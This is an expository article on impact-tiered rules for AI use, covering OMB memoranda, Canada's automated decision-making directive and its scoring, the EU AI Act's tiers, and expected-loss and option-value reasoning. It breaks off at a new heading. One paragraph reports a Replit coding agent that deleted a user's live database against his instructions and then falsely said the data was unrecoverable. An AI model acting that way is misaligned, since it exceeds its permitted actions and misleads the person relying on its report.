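# Impact-tiered restrictions on AI use: how the stakes of a decision determine when human review is required

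## Why the rules attach to the use and not to the model

Impact-tiered restrictions set the safeguards for an AI system according to what people use it for. They sort uses by how much harm an error could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. They leave low-stakes uses alone, forbid a few others and attach conditions to the rest. For the highest-stakes permitted uses, the rules often require that a qualified person review the AI's output and have the power to reject it. The European Union, the United States government, Canada and some companies that supply AI models all have rules of this kind.

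The alternative is to regulate the model itself, meaning the trained software that turns an input into an output, wherever it runs. That does not work well on its own. Suppose a hospital licenses one large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary text, for three jobs. The communications office uses it to draft the staff newsletter. Doctors on the wards use it to summarise patients' charts. An intensive care team uses it to read the record of a patient who is not improving and recommend whether to stop treatment.

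The model, its supplier and its test scores are the same in every case, but the consequences of an error differ. If the model invents a fact in the newsletter, the editor prints a correction. If it leaves a drug allergy out of a chart summary, the harm depends on whether the doctor also opens the chart. If it misreads the intensive care record and the team follows its recommendation, the patient may die, which no correction can undo.

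A rule about the model cannot distinguish between a hospital's uses of it, such as drafting a newsletter and recommending that treatment be stopped in intensive care. Such a rule has to depend on some property of the model, such as its size, its training data or its score on a medical exam. These properties are the same in every use, so the rule must treat every use the same way. A ban would prevent the hospital from using the model to draft its newsletter, while an approval would allow recommendations to stop treatment without review. Requiring a doctor to check every output would take clinical time away from patients to review newsletter drafts.

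A rule about the use can take more into account than a rule about the model. A *use case* is a particular purpose for which people use an AI system, together with its users, the people it affects and the decision it informs. The *deployment context* is the setting of the use, such as a clinic, a benefits office or a police force. A chart summary for a doctor about to change a dose and a chart summary for a billing clerk are different use cases, even if the text is identical.

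Officials have written this reasoning explicitly into their rules. The current American rules are set out in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for US federal agencies. The memorandum requires safeguards proportionate to the risk from a system's intended use, and does not exempt a system because its model has few parameters or learned from little data. Canada's rules for its federal departments cover even an old-fashioned scoring formula that uses no AI, if it replaces or assists an official's judgement.

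The closest official parallel to the hospital's problem is the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, although it concerns civil servants and not doctors. Whether the directive covers a summary depends on how it will be used. The directive covers a summary of a client's information if an officer will use it to determine eligibility for a programme, and it also covers recommending an option to a decision-maker. It does not cover an AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues, or drafting documents that affect nobody's rights or interests. Applied to the hospital, the same rules would cover the recommendation to stop treatment but not the newsletter.

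The chart summary is harder to classify, and the Canadian and American tests can give different results. The Canadian test is met if the system produces information that reaches the officer during the decision. OMB applies its strictest safeguards only where the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for the decision. A summary that a doctor reads alongside the full chart could therefore meet the Canadian test but not the American one.

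### Uses that drift, and dangers that travel with the model

The main practical weakness of this approach is that people can change a use much faster than a company can change a model. The hospital's doctors might start by asking for a summary and, a few weeks later, add a line asking what the model would do. The use would then resemble the one in intensive care, even though nobody had bought or installed anything. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the same problem in European law, where a system designed for a low-risk purpose moves into a higher risk category when someone repurposes it. According to CERRE, the intended purpose is also harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

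Rule-makers have responded by letting a change of use trigger the rules by itself. Canadian departments must bring an older system under the rules, or reassess a newer one, when they apply it to a different group of clients or a different service. Retraining the model doesn't trigger this requirement unless it significantly changes what the system can do. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" also includes a significant change in the AI's context, scope or intended purpose. In the EU, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, part of its online guide to the AI Act. This applies to general-purpose systems too. All of these rules depend on somebody noticing the change, which is less likely when a doctor types an extra line than when an organisation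 starts a new service, which usually has a budget and a project manager.

Some dangers come from the model itself, and a rule about the model makes sense for those. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability wherever it runs, whatever the hospital uses it for. The EU's AI Act therefore covers general-purpose models as well as uses, although the first draft had no provisions on such models, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act's duties on "systemic risk" apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This phrase is easy to confuse with the American term "high-impact", which describes a decision's effect on people, regardless of how advanced the model is. Rules on systemic risk can coexist with rules on use, but they do not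 help a hospital decide which of its three jobs needs a doctor's signature.

### Three outcomes and three kinds of rule-maker

A *tier* is a class of uses that carry the same obligations. The number of tiers varies between schemes, but in each tier the rule-maker allows the use freely, allows it on conditions, or prohibits it. The preamble of the AI Act follows this pattern. In *Recital 26* (DATUREX, 2024), EU lawmakers say they prohibit certain unacceptable practices, set requirements for high-risk systems and impose transparency duties on certain other systems. The scheme places no special burden on any other use.

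Most of the difficulty is in the conditional tiers, because a "condition" can be anything from a notice on a website to approval by a cabinet committee. One such condition is human review, in which a person examines the output and can reject or change it. A rule that requires a person to make the final decision also prohibits the fully automatic version of the same use.

OMB's memorandum has no list of forbidden uses, but it requires an agency to stop any *high-impact use* that does not comply with the minimum safeguards. A use is high-impact if its errors could seriously affect a person's rights, health, safety or livelihood. A noncompliant use can continue only if the agency's chief AI officer grants a *waiver*, a written decision to excuse it from one or more of the safeguards.

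Three kinds of body make these rules, and each kind's rules apply to different people. Legislatures and regulators can bind private companies. EU law divides duties between two parties, and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines both. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the hospital example, the AI company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A nurse who asks a chatbot about her own back pain at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

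Government agencies and buyers make rules for themselves and, through contracts, for the firms that sell to them. OMB's memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. A hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs therefore has to follow it, but a private hospital does not, even if both have bought the same model for the same purpose. The American and Canadian rules both exclude national security systems.

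AI providers are the third kind. A provider's *usage policy* is the part of its contract that sets out what customers may use its models for, and under what conditions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one. Such a policy can bind the private hospital that OMB has no authority over, but it is not a law, and the patient is usually not a party to the contract. The veterans' hospital may have to follow both its agency's rules and its supplier's, which may set different limits.

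### From Canada's directive to a single American category

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, put one of the earliest of these schemes into force on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2021). Before a department puts a system into service, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision. By August 2024, departments had published 22 of these assessments, nearly half of them for immigration systems (Kaye, *AI Governance on the Ground*, 2024). The government most recently amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after a fourth review.

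Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), a federal expert body, proposed five levels of "criticality", its word for a system's potential for harm. It insisted on judging the whole arrangement, including the people involved and the setting, and not the algorithm alone. Level 1 would need no special measures. Operators at Level 2 might have to publish a risk assessment, and those at Level 3 might need a licence before launch. At Level 4 the authorities might also require a live connection to monitor the system constantly, and Level 5 meant a complete or partial ban. The commission's examples of measures mostly concern supervision by public authorities, whereas the Canadian directive requires a person to take part in the individual decision.

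The German commission also wanted the EU to turn its proposals into a regulation. Fortune (2019) predicted that the ideas would spread, since German privacy rules had already influenced the EU's data protection law. Less than five years later, the EU adopted the AI Act, a general regulation with a similar range, from no special duties to prohibition, though the resemblance does not prove that the Act came from the German proposals. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *The National Law Review* reported that month that the duties for high-risk systems, the Act's central tier, would now start later, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

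The United States acted through agency rules. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on 28 March, created two categories. "Rights-impacting" AI was AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. "Safety-impacting" AI was AI that could harm human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed the uses it presumed to belong in each category, and both lists contain the same entry, word for word, on diagnosis, treatment and related medical uses.

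OMB replaced that memorandum on 3 April 2025, after the change of administration, and merged the two categories into one, "high-impact". The merger made sorting simpler, since an agency no longer had to ask whether a treatment decision was a matter of rights or of safety. In 2024, agencies using rights-impacting AI had to notify anyone who suffered an *adverse decision*, such as the denial of a benefit, and let people opt out in favour of a human alternative where practicable. The 2025 minimum practices omit both protections, although agencies must still give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

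The idea that the use should determine the safeguards has survived these changes of government and country. There is much less agreement on which facts about a use should count, as the chart summary showed, and even less on the review itself. OMB requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and leaves agencies to work out what is suitable. The Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision at the upper levels, but an official who clicks "accept" on every recommendation could arguably satisfy that wording. Anyone who writes or applies such rules therefore has to decide which features of a use should trigger human review, and what the reviewer must know, see and be able to do for the review to be worth requiring.

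## Sorting uses by consequence and reversibility

Most schemes sort uses by two features. *Consequence* is the harm that follows if someone acts on a wrong AI output. *Reversibility* is how fully and how soon people can undo that harm, and at what cost. Each term covers several facts, so officials who agree that a use is "serious" may be thinking of different facts.

To grade a consequence, an official needs to know which interest is at stake (life, health, liberty, a home, an income, or only someone's time), how badly an error would damage it, how many people the error would affect, and how likely the error is. An error is often serious by one of these measures and minor by another. A faulty translation on a tax office's website may reach a million readers but only confuse them for an afternoon, while a misread scan can permanently harm a single patient.

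Reversibility depends on how quickly someone notices the error, how hard it is to restore the earlier position, and what can't be restored at all. If a bank's fraud software blocks a customer's card by mistake, a phone call may unblock it in ten minutes. But if he was trying to buy a ticket to travel to his father's funeral and someone else took the last seat, unblocking the card won't get the seat back.

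### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula combines most of these facts for a single decision:

expected loss = p × (h × t + c + r)

Here p is the chance of an error, h the harm per day while the error stands, t the number of days until someone corrects it, c the cost of the repair, and r the loss that remains afterward. Both h and r depend on the interest at stake and the severity of the damage. Multiplying the result by the number of decisions accounts for the number of people affected.

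The figures below are invented. They compare a system that wrongly suspends a welfare benefit with one that leads to a wrongful eviction.

| | Suspended benefit | Eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Harm per day (h) | $40 | $150 |
| Days until correction (t) | 30 | 60 |
| Cost of repair (c) | $200 | $6,000 |
| Lasting loss (r) | $100 | $25,000 |
| Loss if the error happens | $1,500 | $40,000 |
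| Expected loss per decision | $30 | $400 |

The eviction system makes half as many errors, but its expected loss is 13 times as large. The two cases also need different remedies. If a faster appeals process corrected every error within five days, the expected loss from a suspended benefit would fall by two thirds, to $10. The loss from an eviction would fall only to about $318, because most of it comes from the move and from what the family never gets back.

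Suppose a caseworker reviews each decision before it takes effect, at a cost of $25, and catches half the errors. The review saves $15 per benefit decision, less than it costs, and $200 per eviction. On these numbers, an agency should spend on quick appeals for benefits and on prior review for evictions.

That conclusion depends on the numbers in the table, which hold only if the recipient can get through a month without the benefit. If she loses her flat because the benefit stopped, the harm in the eviction column becomes part of the lasting loss from the suspension. This risk is one reason courts have sometimes required a hearing before officials cut a benefit. The formula also counts every day of harm equally, although the fourth week without income is usually worse than the first. And using it requires putting a value on things like a child's change of school, about which reasonable people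 will disagree widely.

### Canada's points and levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns similar facts into points. Department staff currently answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system's data can add up to 55 points, and questions about its impact on people up to 52. The others concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The points a system receives add up to its raw impact score.

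Staff then answer 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, about the steps the department has taken to control the risks, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise the score stays the same. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Score | Impact | Typical effects, in the directive's 2023 wording | Who makes the final decision |
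|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human must |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also define the points before a decision at which people take part. Before the 2025 revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that these people review the system's recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. At the two lower levels, people would check the quality of the system's work and could override it, but the system could still decide individual cases alone.

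A recent assessment by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) illustrates the scoring. The department built a model to find routine applications from foreign students who want to extend their study permits. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), the model can mark an applicant as eligible but never refuses an application or recommends refusal. It sends every other file to an officer, and an officer also makes the final decision on the files it marks as eligible.

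The model's raw score was 58 out of 169, or 34%. Its mitigation score was 69 out of 77, or 90%, so the department could deduct 15% from the raw score, leaving 49.3 points, or 29%. Both percentages fall within Level II, so the directive would have allowed decisions by the model alone, but IRCC chooses to keep an officer in every case.

The deduction matters more near a boundary. A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 48%, which is Level II, and the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The threshold is also all-or-nothing. In an older assessment, when the maximum mitigation score was 46, IRCC (2023) scored 35 and missed the deduction by two points, though its system would have been at Level II either way.

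### What the revision did to reversibility

An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page on the tool said that the levels "are distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current page also lists the context in which the system operates and the risk from its data, so on paper reversibility is now one of several factors rather than a defining feature of a level.

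In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Modification du texte de l'outil d'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* (2025), staff still rate the effects of a decision as "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" or "irreversible", and they choose from four answers to a separate question on how long the effects will last. They must explain their choices and describe what they have done about the risks. Another question covers the effect on people whom the system processes or excludes by mistake, which comes closer to measuring the loss from an error than a question about the decision's effects in general.

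The wording changed more than the practice did, because reversibility alone never determined a system's level. Under the current scoring, a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169 (31%). That would place it at Level II, where a human does not have to make the final decision. Under the older scoring, the same system would have scored 42 out of 126 (33%), which was also Level II. Because the scoring adds points across many questions, a low score on data or project risk can offset an irreversible effect.

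The instructions make this worse by requiring staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, ignorance therefore lowers the level. A department that has never studied how long its errors last should arguably have to assume that they last a long time.

The scores also depend on candid answers. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that sorts old employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department closes the claims in the last group. Staff rated the effects of the decision as reversible and brief, for one point each, while the model's connection to other IT systems added four points. When asked to explain the two ratings, staff wrote that the model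 would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. They pasted the same paragraph under the questions about rights and dignity.

The model scored 30 out of 126, or 24%, which put it at Level I, about three points short of Level II. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), only systems at Level II or above need peer review, in which outside reviewers begin by checking the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the system's impact level. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the review most likely to find the mistake.

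### Grids with two factors

Other rule-makers place each use in a grid instead of adding up points. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published one for medical software in 2014 in *Software as a Medical Device*. One side of the grid is the patient's condition, and the other is how significant the software's information is to the medical decision. Together they determine the software's category, and Category IV has the highest impact.

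| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical when an accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or a similar outcome. Serious situations include those in which timely treatment is important for limiting irreversible consequences. Reversibility therefore helps determine the row in the grid, although it is not a separate axis. A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans would be in Category IV, and one that gives a doctor background information about a mild rash would be in Category I.

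The grid leaves out the chance of error, so two stroke programs belong in the same category even if one makes ten times as many mistakes. That suits a regulator who has to decide how much evidence to demand before anyone knows the error rate, but a hospital can't use the grid to judge whether a particular program is good enough.

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance from the country's media and data protection authorities, has companies use a grid to rate the probability and severity of harm as high or low, then choose one of three arrangements. In the first, a person must approve each decision, as when a doctor considers a diagnosis that an AI system suggests. In the second, a person supervises and takes over if necessary, as a driver does with satellite navigation. In the third, the system runs without human oversight, which the framework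 allows for an online shop's product recommendations.

Under the framework, companies should also consider reversibility, but outside the grid, along with the type of harm and whether human involvement is feasible. One drawback is that a wrongly cancelled concert ticket and a wrongly deleted family photograph may both count as low severity, even though the customer can replace only the ticket.

A grid still has one advantage over the expected-loss formula because it can distinguish risks with the same expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $40,000 and a 40% chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $400. In Singapore's grid, the first would probably fall under low probability and high severity, and the second under high probability and low severity. A company might reasonably treat them differently, because a frequent small error soon shows up in complaints and the company can fix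 it, while a rare disaster may give no warning.

### Grading what people do with language models

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) applies similar grades to language models. It tests them for demographic and other biases and gives more weight to the areas where bias does the most damage. Medical decision support, legal judgement, recruitment and mental health assessment have a weight of three, because errors there can cause irreversible harm. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of two, and news summaries and general-purpose chatbots have a weight of one.

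The researchers ran eight models through twelve datasets, scored each result from 0 to 1 and took the weighted average. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 60.7 out of 100. Results varied widely between areas. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets, so a good score in a low-stakes area did not guarantee a good score in a high-stakes one.

Half of the datasets are in the severe group, and the weighting raises their share of the total only to two thirds. In the invented example above, a wrongful eviction costs about 27 times as much as a wrongly suspended benefit, and a scale from one to three cannot express that gap. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping involves judgement and that medical translation, for instance, would belong in the severe group.

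Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, graded individual tasks instead of whole areas. They studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai, from April and May 2026. An AI classifier judged how reversible each task was, who would see the result, and how large its financial, legal or safety impact could be. It then assigned the task to one of four tiers:

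| Tier | Typical task | Share of graded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private and fully reversible | 20% |
| Operational | Internal, with moderate stakes | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has a high internal impact | 44% |
| High stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

About a third of the conversations involved no task that anyone could act on, so the two upper tiers make up 56% of the graded tasks but only about 37% of all conversations. A task can qualify as "consequential" because outsiders will see the result, even if the user could easily correct it, so the 44% does not measure irreversible work.

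The researchers checked the classifier's labels against their own on only ten conversations for each feature. Agreement was 56% at first. They revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same sample, so the final figure is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, where the AI can carry out an irreversible step itself.

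Even with a generous margin of error, the results count against schemes that grade by type of product. *HALF* puts general-purpose chatbots in its mildest group, but Shao and colleagues found high-stakes tasks in ordinary chatbot use, including in about 24% of conversations about legal and financial matters. Users seemed to recognise the difference, copying the output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones. The chats show no sign of human revision in that 13%, although users may have edited the text afterwards.

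Averages can also mislead. On the study's scale from 0 to 3, personal health and lifestyle conversations averaged 1.19, below software development at 1.37. Most questions about diet and exercise probably have low stakes, but a tier based on that average would also cover the occasional user who describes symptoms of a heart attack.

### The value of being able to change course

The formula already counts irreversible harm through r, the lasting loss, but economists have given a reason to give it more weight. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when its future value is uncertain. Developers can build on the land later, but once they have built on it, they cannot easily turn it back into wilderness. If people will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, leaving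 it alone has an extra benefit, called *option value*, because they can still act on what they learn.

A public landlord faces a similar choice when an AI system flags a flat as abandoned. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time, and repossessing an empty flat today is worth $2,000 because another family can move in. In the other 1% of cases, the tenant is in hospital and the eviction causes a loss of $40,000. Repossessing at once is worth $1,580 on average (99% of $2,000, minus 1% of $40,000), so a landlord who looked only at the average would go ahead.

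Suppose, however, that a housing officer could find out within a week whether the flat was empty by visiting it and calling the tenant's relatives, at a total cost of $100 for the visit and the delay. The landlord would then repossess only empty flats, and the average value would rise to $1,880. Waiting is worth $300 more than acting, even though acting looked profitable. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) proved more generally that a decision-maker who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither argument requires the decision-maker to dislike risk.

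Delaying a decision for human review has option value only if new information will arrive that could change the decision. The housing officer's visit produces such information. A reviewer who looks at the same file as the AI system and has no time to call anyone may still catch an obvious mistake, but the delay is otherwise mostly useless. A rule that requires review of irreversible decisions should therefore give the reviewer a way to get information the system did not have.

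The main objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an AI system detects signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the patient may die because staff spent an hour looking for a reviewer. A family whose application for housing support sits in a queue may be evicted before anyone reads it. In such cases, acting and waiting both rule out later options, so the economic argument does not favour delay. The official has to use the formula to calculate the expected loss from wrongly acting and from wrongly waiting, then compare the two.

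This comparison often supports human review more strongly for one outcome of a decision than for the other. In the hospital from the previous section, stopping treatment in intensive care permanently removes an option, so a doctor's review is very valuable. Doctors can usually stop an antibiotic the day after starting it, so review matters less. IRCC's study permit model likewise speeds up favourable findings and leaves refusals to officers. This approach works less well when a favourable decision can harm someone else, as when a system approves a gun licence or a prisoner's release.

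### Reversible in theory

The hardest cases are those in which each error looks easy to undo. A benefits office may easily restore one suspended payment, but a single faulty software update could suspend 20,000 overnight. If the staff can restore 50 a day, the last person waits 400 days and the average wait is about 200. On the figures used earlier, the loss per person rises from $1,500 to $8,300. Total loss grows faster than the number of errors because a longer queue also increases the average t.

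Canada's 2025 questionnaire measures scale by the share of clients the system will process, not the number. A programme that uses the system for all of its 40 clients would give the same answer, 100%, as one that uses it for all of its 400,000, although the smaller programme could correct all its errors by hand in a week.

Small errors may also go unnoticed. The employment insurance department receives about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number exceeded 1.7 million during the pandemic. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model addressing the same kind of backlog estimated that a claimant who misses an increase loses a median of $300 and an average of $900, and rated the economic impact as "little to no". At that average, every thousand claimants the model misses lose $900,000 in total. Employment and Social Development Canada relied on random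 spot checks and claimants' questions about their files to catch errors. Level I required no notice that an automated system was in use, so many claimants would have had no reason to ask.

Similarly, a right of appeal may not make a decision reversible in practice. IRCC called the effects of a study permit decision reversible because a refused applicant has 90 days to apply again or can go to the Federal Court. Yet Immigration News Canada put the average processing time for an extension at 162 days, longer than many university terms. A student could miss the term even after winning a new decision. Going to court also takes money and legal help that many students lack.

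Suppose 100 people wrongly lose a benefit that would have run for another year. Ten appeal and get it back after 30 days, so by the formula each loses $1,500. The other 90 never appeal and lose $40 a day for the whole year, plus the lasting loss of $100, or $14,700 each. The average loss is about $13,400, nearly nine times the loss for someone who appeals. An agency that estimates t from its appeal files will count only the people who appealed. Checking a random sample of all decisions, including unchallenged ones, would give a better estimate.

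AI agents can take a harmful step before any person sees an output. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database despite his instructions to change nothing. The agent told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried the recovery function anyway and it worked. Whether the deletion was reversible depended on the backups.

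The same command can therefore belong in different tiers in different places. If a clinic copies its records every night and regularly tests the copies, a deletion loses at most a day's work and takes a few hours to repair. If the agent can also delete the copies, the loss may be permanent. If the clinic keeps each copy for only 30 days, a deletion that nobody notices in that time also becomes permanent. Before letting an agent delete anything without approval, the clinic should restore a deleted record as a test, confirm that the agent has no access to the backups, and make sure that someone would notice a missing file before the last copy expires.

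## Contexts treated as high-impact by default

Staff need time to assess how serious and reversible the effects of each AI use would be, and they may not know the answers or may prefer a low score. Many rule-makers therefore name contexts, such as hiring, policing or medical treatment, where they treat AI uses as high-impact before anyone has estimated the potential harm.

Rule-makers can identify high-impact uses in three ways. A *general definition* describes what makes a use high-impact, and officials apply it to each case. A *closed list* names the high-impact uses and excludes all others. A *rebuttable presumption* also starts from a list, but someone can remove a use from it by explaining in writing why it does not belong.

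Suppose a public landlord uses an AI system to choose which tenants to take to court over unpaid rent. Under a general definition, the safeguards start only when an official recognises that an error could lead to someone losing their home, so the system runs without them if nobody checks. Under a closed list, the safeguards apply only if the drafters thought to include evictions. Under a presumption that covers housing, they apply from the first day unless the landlord rebuts the presumption.

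| Method | Missed cases | Needless burden | Room for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| General definition | Few on paper, many if officials never apply it | Low | Officials who want the system interpret the words |
| Closed list | Any grave use the drafters did not foresee | High where an entry is broad | Companies describe a purpose that falls just outside an entry |
| Rebuttable presumption | Unlisted uses, and listed ones that someone wrongly excuses | One written explanation for each harmless use on the list | Staff write formulaic explanations that nobody checks |

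The main American and European rules both mix these methods. OMB has a general definition and adds a list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The EU has a closed list but lets companies exempt some systems on it.

### The American definition and its fifteen presumptions

OMB's definition protects six interests. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

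1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
3. the ability to obtain essential services or resources from the government
4. people's health and physical safety
5. the safety of the public, or infrastructure that the country depends on
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

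OMB names fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Only one is about health, but it is broad, covering the medical functions of devices, the diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients, the allocation of care under public insurance, and the control of health-insurance costs and underwriting.

Eight categories mainly concern rights and benefits. The broadest covers applications for critical federal services, including loans and public housing, along with checks on continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. Another covers federal employment, from screening applicants to dismissing employees. The policing category includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The other five cover risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country, biometric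 identification of people in public spaces, limits on protected speech, enforcement of sanctions and trade controls, and some translation.

The remaining six concern safety. Three are the safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services, the movement of robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone, and the use of force or active defence that could seriously injure someone. The other three are work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents, the design and testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed, and the security of government buildings.

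An official who thinks that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The official does not need the officer's approval first, but the officer can reverse the determination at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as the law allows. Because the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, the officer has a reason to accept weak justifications.

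A use outside all fifteen listed categories is still high-impact if it meets the definition. The definition can therefore cover uses the drafters overlooked, but only if someone applies it to them.

### The European list and the route through product law

Annex III of the AI Act names eight areas, and within each area only certain uses are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive.

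| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admissions, marking, choosing a level of education, detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruitment, and managing people at work |
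| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and dispatch |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim, lie detectors, reliability of evidence, risk of offending, profiling |
| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment, help in examining applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections or referendums |

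A company that wants to sell a system for one of these uses but thinks it poses no significant risk may exempt it on certain grounds, such as that the system performs only a preparatory task. The company must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. It cannot exempt a system that profiles people, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the United States, the agency that will use the system provides the explanation, rather than the seller.

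The second route to high-risk status is through product safety law. It covers an AI system that is a product regulated by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must be assessed by an outside body. Toys, lifts and medical devices can fall under this route. Under the 2026 amendments, a system that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, software that decides where an empty lift waits would be excluded, while software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would still count as a safety component.

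The amendments also exempted machinery from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The main duties under both routes have yet to take effect. Those for the Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

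If a company lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless it significantly changes the design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and older components of certain large EU databases by the end of that year, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A welfare office could therefore use an older system to judge claims for more than two and a half years after the rules on such systems start.

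### What each list leaves out

The two lists overlap on public benefits, policing, immigration, biometric identification and infrastructure. They differ on much else.

| Use | OMB's presumptions | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | Yes | Mostly through the law on medical devices |
| School admissions and marking | No | Yes |
| Hiring | Federal jobs only | Public and private employers |
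| Credit | Federal loans | Credit scores for individuals |
| Emotion recognition | Not by name | Yes |
| Assisting judges, influencing elections | No | Yes |
| Translation that informs an official decision | Yes | Not by name |
| Removing protected speech | Yes | No |
| Enforcing sanctions and export controls | Yes | No |
| Handling hazardous chemicals or biological agents | Yes | Not by name |

Many of these gaps exist because the rules apply to different parties. OMB instructs federal agencies, so it has no reason to list a private bank's credit scores or a private employer's hiring software. EU lawmakers were regulating a market and left military AI out of the Act.

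Other gaps are harder to explain that way. The US government runs schools for military families, for example, but OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact doesn't include education. An admissions tool at such a school could still be high-impact, because access to education is among the six interests, but an official would have to decide that without guidance from the list. A use missing from the EU's list can be added only by changing the law.

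### The argument for a default

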